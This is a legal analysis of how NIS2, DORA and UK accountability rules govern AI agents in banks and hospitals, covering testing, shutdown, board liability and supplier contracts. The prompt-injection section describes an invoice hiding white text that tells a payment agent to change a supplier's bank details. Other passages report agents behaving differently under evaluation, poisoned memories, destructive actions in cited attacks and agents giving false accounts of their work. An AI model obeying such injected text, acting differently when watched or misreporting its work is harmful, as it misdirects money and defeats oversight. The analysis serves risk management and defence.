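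After deployment, DORA requires independent testers to examine every system that supports a critical or important function at least once a year, although the smallest firms are exempt. An agent with a memory may change after the test, so the result describes it only as it was that day. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may behave differently during evaluation, which makes a good result less reassuring. Nannini and colleagues find that researchers have almost no validated methods for evaluating agents that work together. A bank can therefore comply with the duty to test and still know little about how its agent will behave.

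Supervisors also select certain firms for threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers. These firms must run a test at least every three years on the live systems that support several or all of their critical or important functions. If the test covers payments and an agent handles them, the testers could reasonably send the agent an invoice with malicious instructions hidden in it. DORA requires the firm to control the risk of damage during the test, which would take some care with an agent that can move money.

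### Shutdown and recovery

None of these texts requires an off switch specifically for agents. DORA comes close by requiring firms to design their network connections so that they can be severed instantly. Severing the connection would cut the agent off from the payment system, along with everything else that uses that connection. Cancelling the agent's credentials is more precise, but if the agent logs in as the clerk, the bank has to lock her out as well.

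DORA requires firms to keep backups and to check and reconcile their data after an incident. This works well for ledger entries but doesn't bring back money that has left the bank, so controls that operate before an action is taken matter more when the action is irreversible.

Operators also need a clean version of the agent itself to restore, because restarting it won't remove text that an attacker has planted in its memory. The NIS2 annex requires complete backups, including configuration data and data in the cloud, and this wording is broad enough to cover an agent's instructions and memory. Operators may still not know which backup is clean. A survey by Kim and colleagues, cited by Nannini and colleagues, describes poisoned memories that affect behaviour only under particular conditions, so planted text could go unnoticed for months.

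### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it can treat words in a document as instructions. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. Suppose a PDF invoice contains white text on a white background stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should update the record before paying. The agent has permission to do both, so if it follows the instruction, every access check succeeds and the log records the actions as authorised.

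The specific rules on malicious material fit this attack badly. DORA's technical standard requires measures against "malicious codes", and the NIS2 annex requires protection against malicious software. On an ordinary reading, a sentence in an invoice is neither. Both sets of rules address phishing, the nearest equivalent for people, partly through staff training, which does not help an agent.

The general duties to manage risk under NIS2 and DORA cover prompt injection. A deployer must therefore take measures against it, but neither law specifies which ones.

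The research that Nannini and colleagues review suggests that no single defence is enough. Shapira and colleagues attacked deployed agents that had email, a persistent memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. The agents carried out destructive actions, obeyed people who were not their owners and allowed a partial takeover of the system. Kim and colleagues found in a survey that current defences stop individual failures but not attacks that spread from one tool to the next or stay within the agent's permissions. Another analysis in the review found that existing defences can't be highly trustworthy, useful and fast all at once. The review is good evidence that agents in real use are vulnerable, but it gives no success rates for these attacks, so a bank could not use it to estimate how often its own agent would fail.

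### What the "state of the art" can demand

Under NIS2, the state of the art is one factor in deciding which measures are appropriate, so not every organisation has to meet it. DORA's technical standard instead refers in several places to "leading practices".

If no known defence reliably stops prompt injection, neither phrase can require one. But under NIS2 a deployer must still match its security to the risk, however immature the technology. The state of the art already includes ways to limit the damage. The wholesaler could require a person to confirm every change of bank details and prevent the part of the system that reads incoming invoices from making payments. Both measures cost little compared with a large fraudulent transfer, so a food wholesaler under NIS2 would struggle to justify leaving them out.

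If such measures are not enough, the remaining option is not to use the agent for the task. The recitals of the NIS2 annex list avoidance and reduction as ordinary responses to a risk, and reserve acceptance for "exceptional cases". For businesses under the annex, this is the strongest textual argument that some uses of agents are not yet acceptable.

Official security guidance can help establish the state of the art, but ENISA's guidance on agents is limited so far. Nannini and colleagues mention an older ENISA publication on autonomous agents that recommends building in security from the start and covers threats such as false identities and poisoned memory. In July 2026, ENISA (2026) issued initial recommendations for authorities, service providers and others on building up operational defences against "machine-speed threats".

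In joint guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to manage the agents they deploy within their existing security frameworks, although they concede that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents. CISA, the US cyber agency that co-wrote the guidance, emphasises restricted access, strong identity management and continuous monitoring in its summary. The guidance is not binding, and none of the five countries that issued it is in the EU. A European supervisor could still cite it as evidence of what competent organisations do, and a deployer that ignored it would need a good explanation.

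The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would rule out paying suppliers and scheduling operating theatres. The EU's NIS2 and DORA contain no such limit, but a hospital that lets an agent schedule its theatres must be able to show that its controls are adequate for a task that patients depend on.

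## The duties and liability of boards and senior managers

Someone in the organisation that deploys an AI agent must answer to regulators for it, because the agent cannot do so itself. NIS2 and DORA place this duty on the organisation's top management. The UK's financial rules go further and assign it to a named individual.

### What NIS2 requires of a board

Article 20 of *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* requires an organisation's management body to approve the security measures taken under Article 21 and oversee their implementation. Member states must make it possible to hold the management body liable if the organisation infringes Article 21. Members of the management body must also take training, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes as giving them enough knowledge to identify and assess cybersecurity risks. The directive doesn't define "management body", so national law determines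 who belongs to it.

The board must approve the organisation's measures, but not each system. A hospital's directors must therefore approve its policies on matters such as access and backups, but they don't have to vote on its scheduling agent. Policies written before the hospital had agents may not deal with software that chooses its own steps, and a board that never revisits them is doing little to oversee them. The detailed annex for cloud and managed-service providers is stricter. It requires the management body, or an accountable person who reports to it, to accept the risks that remain after the organisation has taken its measures. If a bank's IT subsidiary runs the invoice agent, the subsidiary's management body or that accountable person must therefore accept the remaining risk that a prompt injection will succeed.

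Germany implemented Article 20 in section 38 of its cybersecurity statute, the BSIG, which has been in force since 6 December 2025, according to Compliance Kit's *Section 38 BSIG*. Compliance Kit summarises the managers' duty as approving and monitoring the measures, but HiSolutions (2025), a German consultancy, describes it as implementing and supervising them. Implementing is more demanding than approving, because a manager can approve a policy and then give it no further attention.

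Managers who culpably breach these duties are liable to their own organisation. If a Munich hospital's managers ignored repeated warnings about the scheduling agent and the hospital had to cancel forty operations, the hospital could claim its losses from them, but section 38 would give the patients no such claim. The form of liability depends on national law, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, so other countries' rules may differ. Article 20 also does not affect national rules on the liability of public institutions and officials, so the managers of a municipal hospital may be less exposed than those of a private one.

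Germany's cybersecurity office, the BSI, has published guidance on the training, *Schulung für Geschäftsleitungen* (2026), whose title page also recommends it to managers of companies the law does not cover. Neither Article 20 nor its German version requires the training to cover agents, but directors who have learned only about phishing and backups would struggle to oversee an agent.

### Ultimate responsibility under DORA

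DORA requires more of a bank's board. Under the text reproduced in Advisera's *Article 5*, the management body must "define, approve, oversee and be responsible for" the arrangements for managing ICT risk, and bears "ultimate responsibility" for that risk. Few-Wiegratz (2026), in *DORA Management Body Requirements*, counts nine specific duties and says none of them can be delegated. They include setting clear roles for all ICT functions and approving the policy on outside technology suppliers. Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Digital operational resilience starts at the top* describes Article 5 as a deep change, although boards already had some responsibility for technology.

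The most useful of these duties for agents is setting the firm's tolerance for ICT risk. A bank's board would have to decide, at least in general terms, how much money an invoice agent may misdirect before the bank restricts it or switches it off. DORA doesn't prescribe a figure or require one for each system. But a board that lets software move money without discussing acceptable losses would struggle to show that it manages the risk.

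Under DORA, the board as a whole is responsible for the risk from an AI agent, even if the head of payments chooses the agent and runs it every day. DORA requires all but the smallest firms to assign oversight of ICT risk to a control function, but it doesn't make one director personally answerable for a particular agent.

### A named person in the UK

The UK introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, when confidence in financial supervision was low after the financial crisis, according to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*. The regime assigns responsibility to individuals, somewhat like the US requirement that chief executives and finance chiefs certify their company's financial controls.

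*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explains that a financial firm divides responsibility for its business among senior managers, whom the FCA must approve. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches in the area it covers. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the regulators can also act against a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to keep the business under effective control. If an AI agent pays the wrong supplier, the regulator would therefore examine what the head of payments did beforehand to prevent it, rather than treat her as automatically at fault.

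Finn, Stringer and Nakvi, in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*, observe that the regime never required senior managers to perform every activity personally. A manager who answers for 300 clerks can also answer for an agent. Her duty is the same in both cases, but the comparison works less well for how she fulfils it. She can ask a clerk why he made a payment and expect a usable answer, whereas an agent's account of its own work may be false. An agent can also repeat one mistake in thousands of payments before anyone notices.

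Mills assesses the regime against five levels of AI autonomy and finds that it works well on the first three, where a person still makes the decisions. On the fourth, the AI prepares an action and a person authorises it, which makes oversight more difficult. On the fifth, the AI acts within set limits while a person monitors the results, and a manager may struggle to prove that anyone had meaningful control. The invoice agent works on both of the top levels, so a senior manager at a UK bank would find it easier to show that they took reasonable steps over the few large payments that a person approves than over the many small ones that the agent makes within its limits.

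Some firms object that it is too burdensome to answer for AI systems that managers don't fully understand. The FCA replies that it can reasonably expect managers to have some understanding of them, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). In January 2026 a committee of MPs asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, which cover governance and accountability, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, thought the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects, as Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports.

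The FCA addressed agents directly on 23 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they built the system or bought it. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls those risks require, in real time and under stress. This gives senior managers a useful list of topics, but they must still judge how much control is enough.

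### Fines, orders and bans

NIS2 requires national law to set the maximum fine at or above a specified level. Countries may choose a higher maximum, and authorities may impose lower fines in individual cases.

| Rules | Maximum fine for the organisation | Action against individuals |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, essential organisations | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Liability under national law; temporary ban from management |
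| NIS2, important organisations | At least €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Liability under national law |
| DORA, financial firms | Set by national law | Penalties under conditions set by national law |
| UK Senior Managers regime | No fixed limit | Fine with no fixed limit; ban from the industry |

These NIS2 fines are for failing to take security measures or report incidents. A board's failure to approve the measures, as Article 20 requires, doesn't by itself lead to a fine, although an organisation with such a board may well lack adequate measures too. Each country can decide whether to fine public bodies.

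Bastion's *NIS 2 Management Liability* lists temporary management bans among the sanctions for essential organisations, but a supervisor must try other measures first. Suppose a supervisor finds that a 900-bed hospital's scheduling agent can alter patient records it has no reason to touch. The supervisor would first issue warnings or orders. If these didn't work, it would set a deadline, and the authorities could seek to bar the hospital's chief executive from management only if the hospital missed it. The ban would end once the hospital fixed the problem, so its purpose is to force compliance. The directive provides no such ban for important organisations, which also face inspections only after some sign of a breach.

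DORA leaves the size of fines to member states, so the same failure could cost a bank more in one country than in another. According to Few-Wiegratz, authorities may also penalise individual board members, subject to national law. Authorities can also require a firm to stop any practice that breaches DORA, temporarily or permanently. For a bank that relies on an agent, this power may matter more than a fine, because it could mean taking the agent out of the payment process.

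It is unclear whether any authority has used these powers over an AI system. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has found failings in how more than 200 financial companies use AI, and that lawyers expect supervision and enforcement to follow. In Germany, the managers' duties under section 38 are only a year old, so there has been little time for a company to be inspected, miss a deadline and be sanctioned.

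A UK case about conventional software gives some idea of what enforcement could look like. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. After TSB moved to a new IT system in 2018, many customers could not use their accounts properly. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its main IT supplier adequately. The regulator could apply the same reasoning to a manager who accepted an AI model supplier's assurances without checking them.

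### What remains unsettled

Under these rules, an organisation can't escape its duties by telling its supervisor that the software made the decision. Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026) reports that the FCA's David Geale told MPs that individuals in financial firms are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers. The rules establish who must answer to the supervisor, but they leave other questions about accountability open.

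The largest open question, under the UK regime as well as NIS2 and DORA, is how much human review is enough. The EU AI Act has separate human oversight duties, but only for certain systems. Requiring a person to approve every action wouldn't necessarily help. A manager who approves 200 payments an hour, for example, is barely reviewing them, and Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack information or trust the AI too readily.

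It is also unclear who within an organisation should own an agent. Suppose a bank's purchasing team wrote an agent's instructions, its accounts team relies on the agent's payments, and its IT team controls the agent's access. DORA's technical standard requires the bank to record an owner for each ICT asset but doesn't specify which team that should be. If the bank names the head of IT, she may be able to keep the software running but not know whether a delivery surcharge is acceptable. The UK regime has a similar difficulty when an agent's work crosses the areas of two senior managers. Addleshaw Goddard raises the possibility of a specific senior manager for AI. The regulator would then have one person to question, but that person might know too little about the business the agent serves.

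Neither NIS2 nor DORA gives people outside the organisation a right to compensation if an agent harms them, and fines don't go to the victim. A supplier whose payment went to a fraudster can still demand its money under its contract. A patient whose operation the hospital cancelled would have to rely on national liability law, and might have to prove the hospital's fault without access to the agent's logs. Mills expects responsibility to become harder to attribute as people delegate more to agents, and recommends that the FCA clarify who is liable.

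### Whether general duties are enough

The FCA has long maintained that it doesn't need AI-specific rules. Its chair, Ashley Alder, calls its reliance on general duties "critical" to keeping pace with change, according to UKTN's *Landmark review of AI in finance presents warning of risk* (2026). There is a good case for this view, because a rule that a person must approve every payment above €10,000 would be too strict for some firms and too lax for others. A duty to take reasonable steps adjusts to the risk and leaves the decision with the managers who know the business. Mills reports that no firm wanted to change the accountability model, but this is weak evidence because firms have an interest in keeping rules flexible.

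The strongest objection to relying on general duties is that managers may learn what a duty required only after something has gone wrong. Witnesses told MPs that firms had "little practical clarity" about how to apply existing rules to AI, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026). As a result, cautious managers may reject useful agents, and careless ones may treat the lack of detail as permission. This is a strong argument for clearer guidance, but not yet for replacing the general duties.

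Another criticism is that general duties leave supervisors judging paperwork. Absolute Security, a consultancy, sees Article 20 as an incentive for real governance but observes that some advisers reduce it to an annual checklist. It expects liability proceedings to examine whether the board approved the measures, oversaw them and took training. A hospital could prove all of this with minutes and certificates even if the employee who checks the agent's schedules clicks "accept" without reading them.

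Defenders of general duties can answer that supervisors can look beyond the paperwork. NIS2 lets them inspect organisations and order security audits, and DORA requires firms to test their important systems. Mills wants firms to show how their controls work in live operation. This answers the criticism only if supervisors ask for such evidence. Evidence about human review would not be hard to collect. The hospital could mix twenty deliberately faulty schedules into a test batch and count how many the employee rejects. Neither NIS2 nor DORA specifically requires that test, so a supervisor who wants the result will probably have to ask for it.

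## Contracts with the suppliers of models, agents and tools

A bank's board is responsible for the bank's AI agent even if other companies built it and keep it running. DORA, the EU's resilience law for finance, affects those companies mainly through their customers. It requires a bank to include certain terms in its contracts, and a supplier that wants the bank's business has to accept them. Goodwin, a law firm that has represented suppliers facing these demands, explains in *Frontier AI and DORA* that they affect even unregulated technology companies outside the EU. A supplier can legally refuse the terms, but a bank that signs a contract without them breaks the law. The authorities directly oversee only suppliers they have designated as critical. That group could come to include specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026).

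Suppose some of a bank's customer payments fail every day because the recipient's details are incomplete. The bank buys an agent from company A to find the missing details, correct each payment and release it. A built the agent on B's language model and runs it on C's cloud. The agent can also look for tools online, and one morning it checks a recipient's address in a business directory run by D, a company nobody at the bank has heard of.

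### Checks before signing

The bank first has to decide whether A provides an "ICT service", which the European Union's DORA defines as a digital or data service provided through ICT systems "on an ongoing basis". For an agent that A hosts and the bank uses every day, Nannini and colleagues are too cautious in writing that the provider "may be" an ICT service provider. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Clarifying the treatment of ICT-enabled financial services under DORA* (2025), the European Commission has confirmed that the definition is intentionally broad and that each financial firm must classify the services it uses.

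The same clarification exempts regulated financial services. If A were a licensed payment institution that repaired payments as part of its regulated service, the bank would treat the repairs as a financial service even if A used an agent to provide them, and DORA's supplier rules would not apply to that contract.

The bank must also decide whether the agent supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would materially harm the bank's performance, services or legal compliance. Customer payments almost certainly qualify. Paying the bank's own suppliers may not, because paying a cleaning company a week late would do the bank little harm. The definition also covers "defective" performance, which weakens any argument that the agent does not support such a function because staff can repair payments by hand if it stops. An agent that sends customers' money to the wrong accounts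 can do more damage than one that stops.

Article 28 then requires the bank to investigate whether A is suitable, identify the risks and conflicts of interest, and check A's security standards. The bank must also tell its supervisor about any planned contract for a critical or important function. In its guidance on AI, the German supervisor BaFin advises firms to consider future changes to the model, such as retraining, when they make these checks, even if the supplier makes all the changes.

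Article 29 also requires the bank to assess the risk of depending too heavily on one company. It must consider how easily it could replace A and whether it already relies on A, or on closely connected companies, for other critical services. With agents, the dependence may lie further down the supply chain. If a competitor's agent also runs on B's model, switching to it would not protect the bank against a failure at B.

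### The supplier register

The bank must keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services and give it to its supervisor on request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out what the register contains. Each supplier has a rank, which is 1 if it contracts directly with the bank and higher if it is a subcontractor. A has rank 1 and B has rank 2. C has rank 2 if it hosts A's software and rank 3 if it hosts B's model, and it may well do both.

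The only subcontractors the register has to list are those that "effectively underpin" a service for a critical or important function, including any whose disruption would impair the service's security or continuity. The payment agent cannot work without a model or a server, so B and C both belong in the register. If the agent only paid the bank's own suppliers, and the bank did not class that function as important, the bank would have to list only A.

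Different contracts would change these results. If the bank connected A's agent to the bank's own account with B, B would become a direct supplier. If B had published its model for anyone to download and A ran a copy, B would provide no ongoing service and would be neither a supplier nor a subcontractor. The bank would record the model as a software asset, and any promises to the bank about how the model performs would come only from A.

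### What the contract must contain

Article 30 requires a written contract that describes the service, sets service levels, specifies where the supplier will process data, and ensures that the bank can recover its data if the supplier fails or the contract ends. The supplier must cooperate with the bank's supervisors. It must also help the bank during an ICT incident linked to its service, either free or at a price agreed in advance. If the agent sends a batch of payments to the wrong accounts, and this counts as an ICT incident, A can't use the emergency to negotiate a higher fee.

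The bank must also be able to end the contract in cases such as a significant breach, proven weaknesses in the supplier's risk management, or a material change that could affect the service.

Contracts for critical or important functions need stricter terms. A must test its contingency plans, take part in the bank's threat-led penetration tests and report developments that could materially affect its service. The contract must give the bank and its supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect and audit A. It must also provide a transition period in which A continues the service while the bank moves to a replacement. The bank also needs a tested plan for leaving A without disrupting its business.

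For an agent, the most useful of these terms may be the one requiring "precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets". Suppliers commonly promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, but an agent can meet that target and still correct payments wrongly. The bank could instead require A to make no more than one wrong correction in 50,000, measured on a monthly sample. DORA leaves the choice of targets to the parties. BaFin's guidance mentions performance, availability, security, response time and computing capacity, but not the accuracy of an agent's decisions.

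### Subcontractors

A separate technical standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025), governs subcontracting for critical or important functions. It took effect on 22 July 2025, six months after DORA began to apply. The law firm Pillsbury warns that firms may have to reopen contracts that omit the standard's requirements or follow an earlier, rejected draft.

Before signing, the bank must decide whether A may use subcontractors. A must be able to identify the subcontractors involved in the critical service, and they must give the bank and its supervisor the same inspection rights as A does. The contract must make A responsible for the work of B and C and require A to keep the service running if one of them fails. A must also tell the bank about material changes to its subcontracting early enough for the bank to assess them. A can make the changes if the bank approves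 them or doesn't object within the notice period, so a bank that doesn't read its suppliers' notices may accept a new model company by default.

These rules require A to pass the bank's demands on to B, which is difficult if A has twenty employees and B is one of the largest AI companies. The bank probably has more bargaining power than A but has no contract with B. If B refuses to allow inspections, the bank can't lawfully let A use B's model for this function. The bank could contract with B directly, but it would then have to obtain the same rights itself.

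### Tools that the agent chooses

D is the hardest of the four companies to classify. The register rules define a supply chain as "a sequence of contractual arrangements", and neither A nor the bank has signed anything with D. D may be an ICT service provider to its regular customers, but one address check is hardly an ongoing service to the bank. On this reading, D does not belong in the register, even though it may have received a customer's details. If the agent uses D's directory every day for six months, D looks much more like a supplier. DORA does not specify when occasional use becomes ongoing.

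The answer also changes if using a tool creates a contract. A 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* allows customers to use third-party services at their own discretion, and a customer that accesses such a service agrees to its terms. If B used the same clause, A could enter a contract with D that no person had read, and D might become a subcontractor that A never announced. If the bank held the account with B, the bank itself could enter the contract with D, without the checks in Article 28 or the terms in Article 30. Whether software can bind a company like this depends on contract law.

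| Company | Role under DORA | In the register? | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (agent) | Direct ICT service provider | Yes, rank 1 | With the bank, including the stricter terms |
| B (model) | A's subcontractor | Yes, rank 2 | With A, including inspection rights for the bank |
| C (cloud) | Subcontractor of A, B or both | Yes, rank 2 or 3 | With A or B, including inspection rights for the bank |
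| D (tool) | Usually neither | Probably not | None, or terms that nobody read |

D is difficult because DORA's supplier rules assume that people choose and assess a supplier before using it. Similarly, BaFin's guidance is that when AI subcontractors support a critical or important function, the firm should know at all times which parties are processing data. A bank can't know this if its agent can contact any tool on the internet.

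The obvious remedy is a list of approved tools, enforced by software outside the model. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) presents a program that checks each request before it reaches a tool. The supplier must meet seven conditions, including approval, an active contract and a permitted data location. The program would have blocked the call to D, and it also removes any data that a tool isn't supposed to receive.

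Their tests also show a danger in letting an agent switch between tools. In 150 simulated cases, a tool carried out an action but did not return a usable reply. Simply trying the next supplier repeated the action every time, so a payment agent would have paid twice. Waghmare and Sufi's program instead stopped and recorded which supplier to check with. The tests used scripted requests and no language model, so they show that the mechanism works but not how useful an agent would still be under it. The program also depends on the bank to assess suppliers properly and to give the agent no other way to reach them.

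A supporter of the present rules would be largely right to say that the bank caused the problem with D by giving its agent too much freedom. DORA limits access to what approved functions need, and unlimited access to outside tools is hard to reconcile with that. But the bank has to infer this limit from DORA's rules on access, because DORA's supplier rules deal with contracts and D doesn't have one. The limit also has a drawback: an agent that can't find an address in its approved directories has to stop and ask a person.

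### The shorter duty under NIS2

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, gives much less detailed instructions to a hospital that buys a scheduling agent. Article 21(2)(d) lists supply-chain security among the minimum measures, including relationships with "direct suppliers or service providers". Article 21(3) requires the hospital to consider each direct supplier's particular vulnerabilities, product quality and security practices, including how it develops software. The hospital must also consider any EU-level risk assessments of critical supply chains. NIS2 itself doesn't require a supplier register, specific contract terms or a plan for leaving a supplier. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law, sets security requirements for the makers of digital products.

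If the hospital bought its agent through the same chain of companies, it would have to assess A. It would assess B and C mainly by asking how A manages them. That is a reasonable question because the quality of A's agent depends on B's model. D could count as a direct service provider because the agent contacts it without going through A, but the hospital can't assess the vulnerabilities of a company it doesn't know about.

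The detailed annex for cloud companies, managed-service providers and similar businesses comes closer to DORA, but it doesn't bind the hospital. It requires a register of direct suppliers and, where appropriate, contract terms on incidents, audits and subcontracting.

### Terms that a customer cannot negotiate

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) predicts that suppliers will resist making promises about how agents perform, because unwanted actions are hard to foresee. It also explains that rules like DORA's can help, because suppliers are more likely to offer certain terms if regulators require customers to obtain them, as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority does for IT outsourcing.

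Some suppliers already offer contract terms written for DORA. Microsoft's *DORA contract mapping* describes a standard addendum for financial firms, which includes extra termination rights for customers that reject a material change involving an important subcontractor. DeepL, which supplies AI translation, maintains that its *DORA Addendum* and its other contract documents together fulfil Article 30. In December 2026, the public list of terms in Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center* did not include a DORA addendum, although Anthropic may agree one with individual customers.

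Defenders of the rules can cite these addenda as good evidence that the law can improve contracts even for small banks with little bargaining power. But the supplier writes the addendum and will naturally choose the wording that burdens it least. Goodwin advises suppliers to keep customers' demands proportionate, as far as commercial realities permit. DORA does require both sides to consider standard clauses written by public authorities, which would give a small bank a more neutral starting point.

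A contract that fully complies with DORA may still leave the bank with most of the loss, because Article 30 does not require A to compensate the bank for the agent's mistakes. If A's standard terms limit its liability to one year's fees, DORA gives the bank no right to a higher limit.

### Updates, withdrawals and exit

BaFin's guidance says that unannounced changes to a third party's model make testing harder, and Jones Day's summary describes such updates as frequent. The subcontracting standard requires A to give notice before making a material change to its "subcontracting arrangements", which would cover a switch from B to another model company. It probably doesn't cover an update to B's model, because the arrangements stay the same. The bank has a better argument that it must be told about an update if its contract includes an accuracy target, because A must report developments that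 could materially affect its ability to meet agreed service levels. Otherwise the bank needs to have negotiated a separate term on model updates.

Suppliers can also withdraw a model altogether, sometimes against their will. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Its other models remained available.

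Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*). When its safeguards blocked a request to the restored model, Anthropic redirected the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A bank that had tested its agent only with Fable 5 could therefore receive some answers from a model it had never tested.

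DORA's contract terms would have given a European bank little protection against such an order, because notice periods and compulsory transition periods don't help if the supplier can't lawfully continue the service. Contracting with a European company doesn't solve this either. For example, OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) names an Irish company as the party for customers in the European Economic Area, but a US order to its parent could still interrupt the service. The subcontracting standard does require banks to consider the location of a subcontractor's parent company and to reassess geopolitical risks periodically.

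The exit plan would have helped if the bank had prepared and tested a replacement. BaFin's guidance recommends that, before signing, a firm check which models, data and settings it can export, and that it regularly store copies away from the cloud provider. The bank normally can't take a hosted commercial model with it. It can keep its instructions, tool settings, the agent's memory and a set of test cases, but it may have to rewrite the instructions for the new model. BaFin also suggests using models from several suppliers, which reduces dependence but costs more to operate and maintain.

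Regulators' figures suggest that many firms would struggle to leave a supplier. Waghmare and Sufi cite a finding by the European Central Bank's supervisors that 82% of externally outsourced critical functions were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. That figure is for the end of 2023, before agents were common, so it is evidence about outsourcing in general. Waghmare and Sufi also cite the European Supervisory Authorities, which attributed 29% of the 3,383 major ICT incidents in 2025 to failures at third parties.

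DORA requires firms to test their exit plans, but a test can be almost meaningless. Waghmare and Sufi found that their own program for approving replacement suppliers could approve a supplier that had been given no test cases, because no case had failed. A supervisor should therefore ask the bank how many real payment repairs the replacement model handled in the test and how many it got wrong.

### What an audit can show

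DORA gives the bank strong rights to audit A, and the subcontracting standard extends them to B and C. Under BaFin's guidance, these rights should include access to AI logs, training environments and security measures. Auditors can use them to check whether B protects its model, records its updates and keeps each customer's data separate. If the service is technically complex, DORA requires the bank to verify that its auditors have the necessary skills.

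In practice the bank may see less. DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an audit would affect the supplier's other clients. In such cases, Microsoft's *Financial Services DORA Addendum* (2024) requires the company to make commercially reasonable efforts to offer an alternative that gives similar assurance. Suppliers also offer reports by outside auditors, such as Anthropic's SOC 2 reports on its security controls. These reports mean that a large supplier does not have to admit hundreds of banks to its data centres, but they describe its general controls rather than the bank's own agent.

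Even with full access, an auditor might not find out why the agent changed a particular account number, because they can't read the reason from the model's weights. Defenders of the rules can fairly reply that supplier audits were never meant to explain individual decisions. The bank has its own logs and tests for that, and it can stop using an agent that makes too many mistakes, even if it never learns why.

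That reply works only if the bank can reconstruct what happened. If B has replaced the model since the mistake, the bank may not be able to rerun the case under the same conditions. It would need a record of which model version handled each payment, and access to old versions for long enough to investigate. DORA's list of compulsory contract terms includes neither, so the bank has to negotiate for both.

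## Rules that bind AI developers directly as suppliers

A bank often has no contract with the developer of the model inside its agent, so it can't negotiate terms with that developer. Three EU laws can still bind the developer. Financial authorities can designate it for direct supervision under DORA, NIS2 can cover it as an organisation, and the Cyber Resilience Act can cover the agent as a product.

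### How DORA designates a supplier

Article 31 of the European Union's DORA lets the three European Supervisory Authorities designate a technology supplier as a critical third-party provider. They must consider how much a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers rely on it for critical or important functions, and how hard it would be to replace. Indirect reliance counts too, so an AI developer can qualify even if banks use its model only inside other companies' agents.

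The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns these criteria into a test with two steps. To pass the first, a supplier must meet all of these conditions:

- It supports critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms in one category, such as banks or insurers, and those firms hold at least 10% of the category's assets.
- It does the same for systemically important banks (one of global importance is enough) and for other firms that supervisors class as systemic.
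- At least 10% of the firms in a category have no other supplier with enough capacity for such a service, or would find it "highly difficult" to move.

In the second step, the authorities judge matters that are harder to count, such as how badly firms would suffer if the service stopped.

Whether a developer meets the first condition depends on what banks use its model for, as well as how many use it. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), but a bank whose staff only use a model to draft emails doesn't count towards the 10% threshold. The same article reports that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, described most current uses as having limited autonomy. If banks started using the same model to repair customer payments, its developer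 could pass 10% without gaining any customers.

The third condition is more open to argument. Several developers sell capable models, so a bank can usually find another supplier. But DORA also considers the cost and risk of migrating, and a bank that has tested its payment agent with only one model would have to repeat much of that testing.

The authorities take their figures mainly from the supplier registers that financial firms keep. If firms leave out the developer behind an agent, that developer will look less important than it is, although the authorities can also use other data.

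### No AI specialists on the list yet

EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, announced the first list on 18 November 2025 in *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The list names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). It does not include Anthropic or OpenAI.

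Officials indicated at a Paris conference on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. The officials announced no designation and gave no timetable.

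A developer can also apply for designation itself, and the authorities must decide within six months. One reason to apply is that supervision might reassure cautious banks. The developer would have to pay fees that cover the cost of its oversight, and it would still face its customers' contract demands, because designation does not relieve banks of their own duties. A company from outside the EU must also set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation, or financial firms are no longer allowed to use it.

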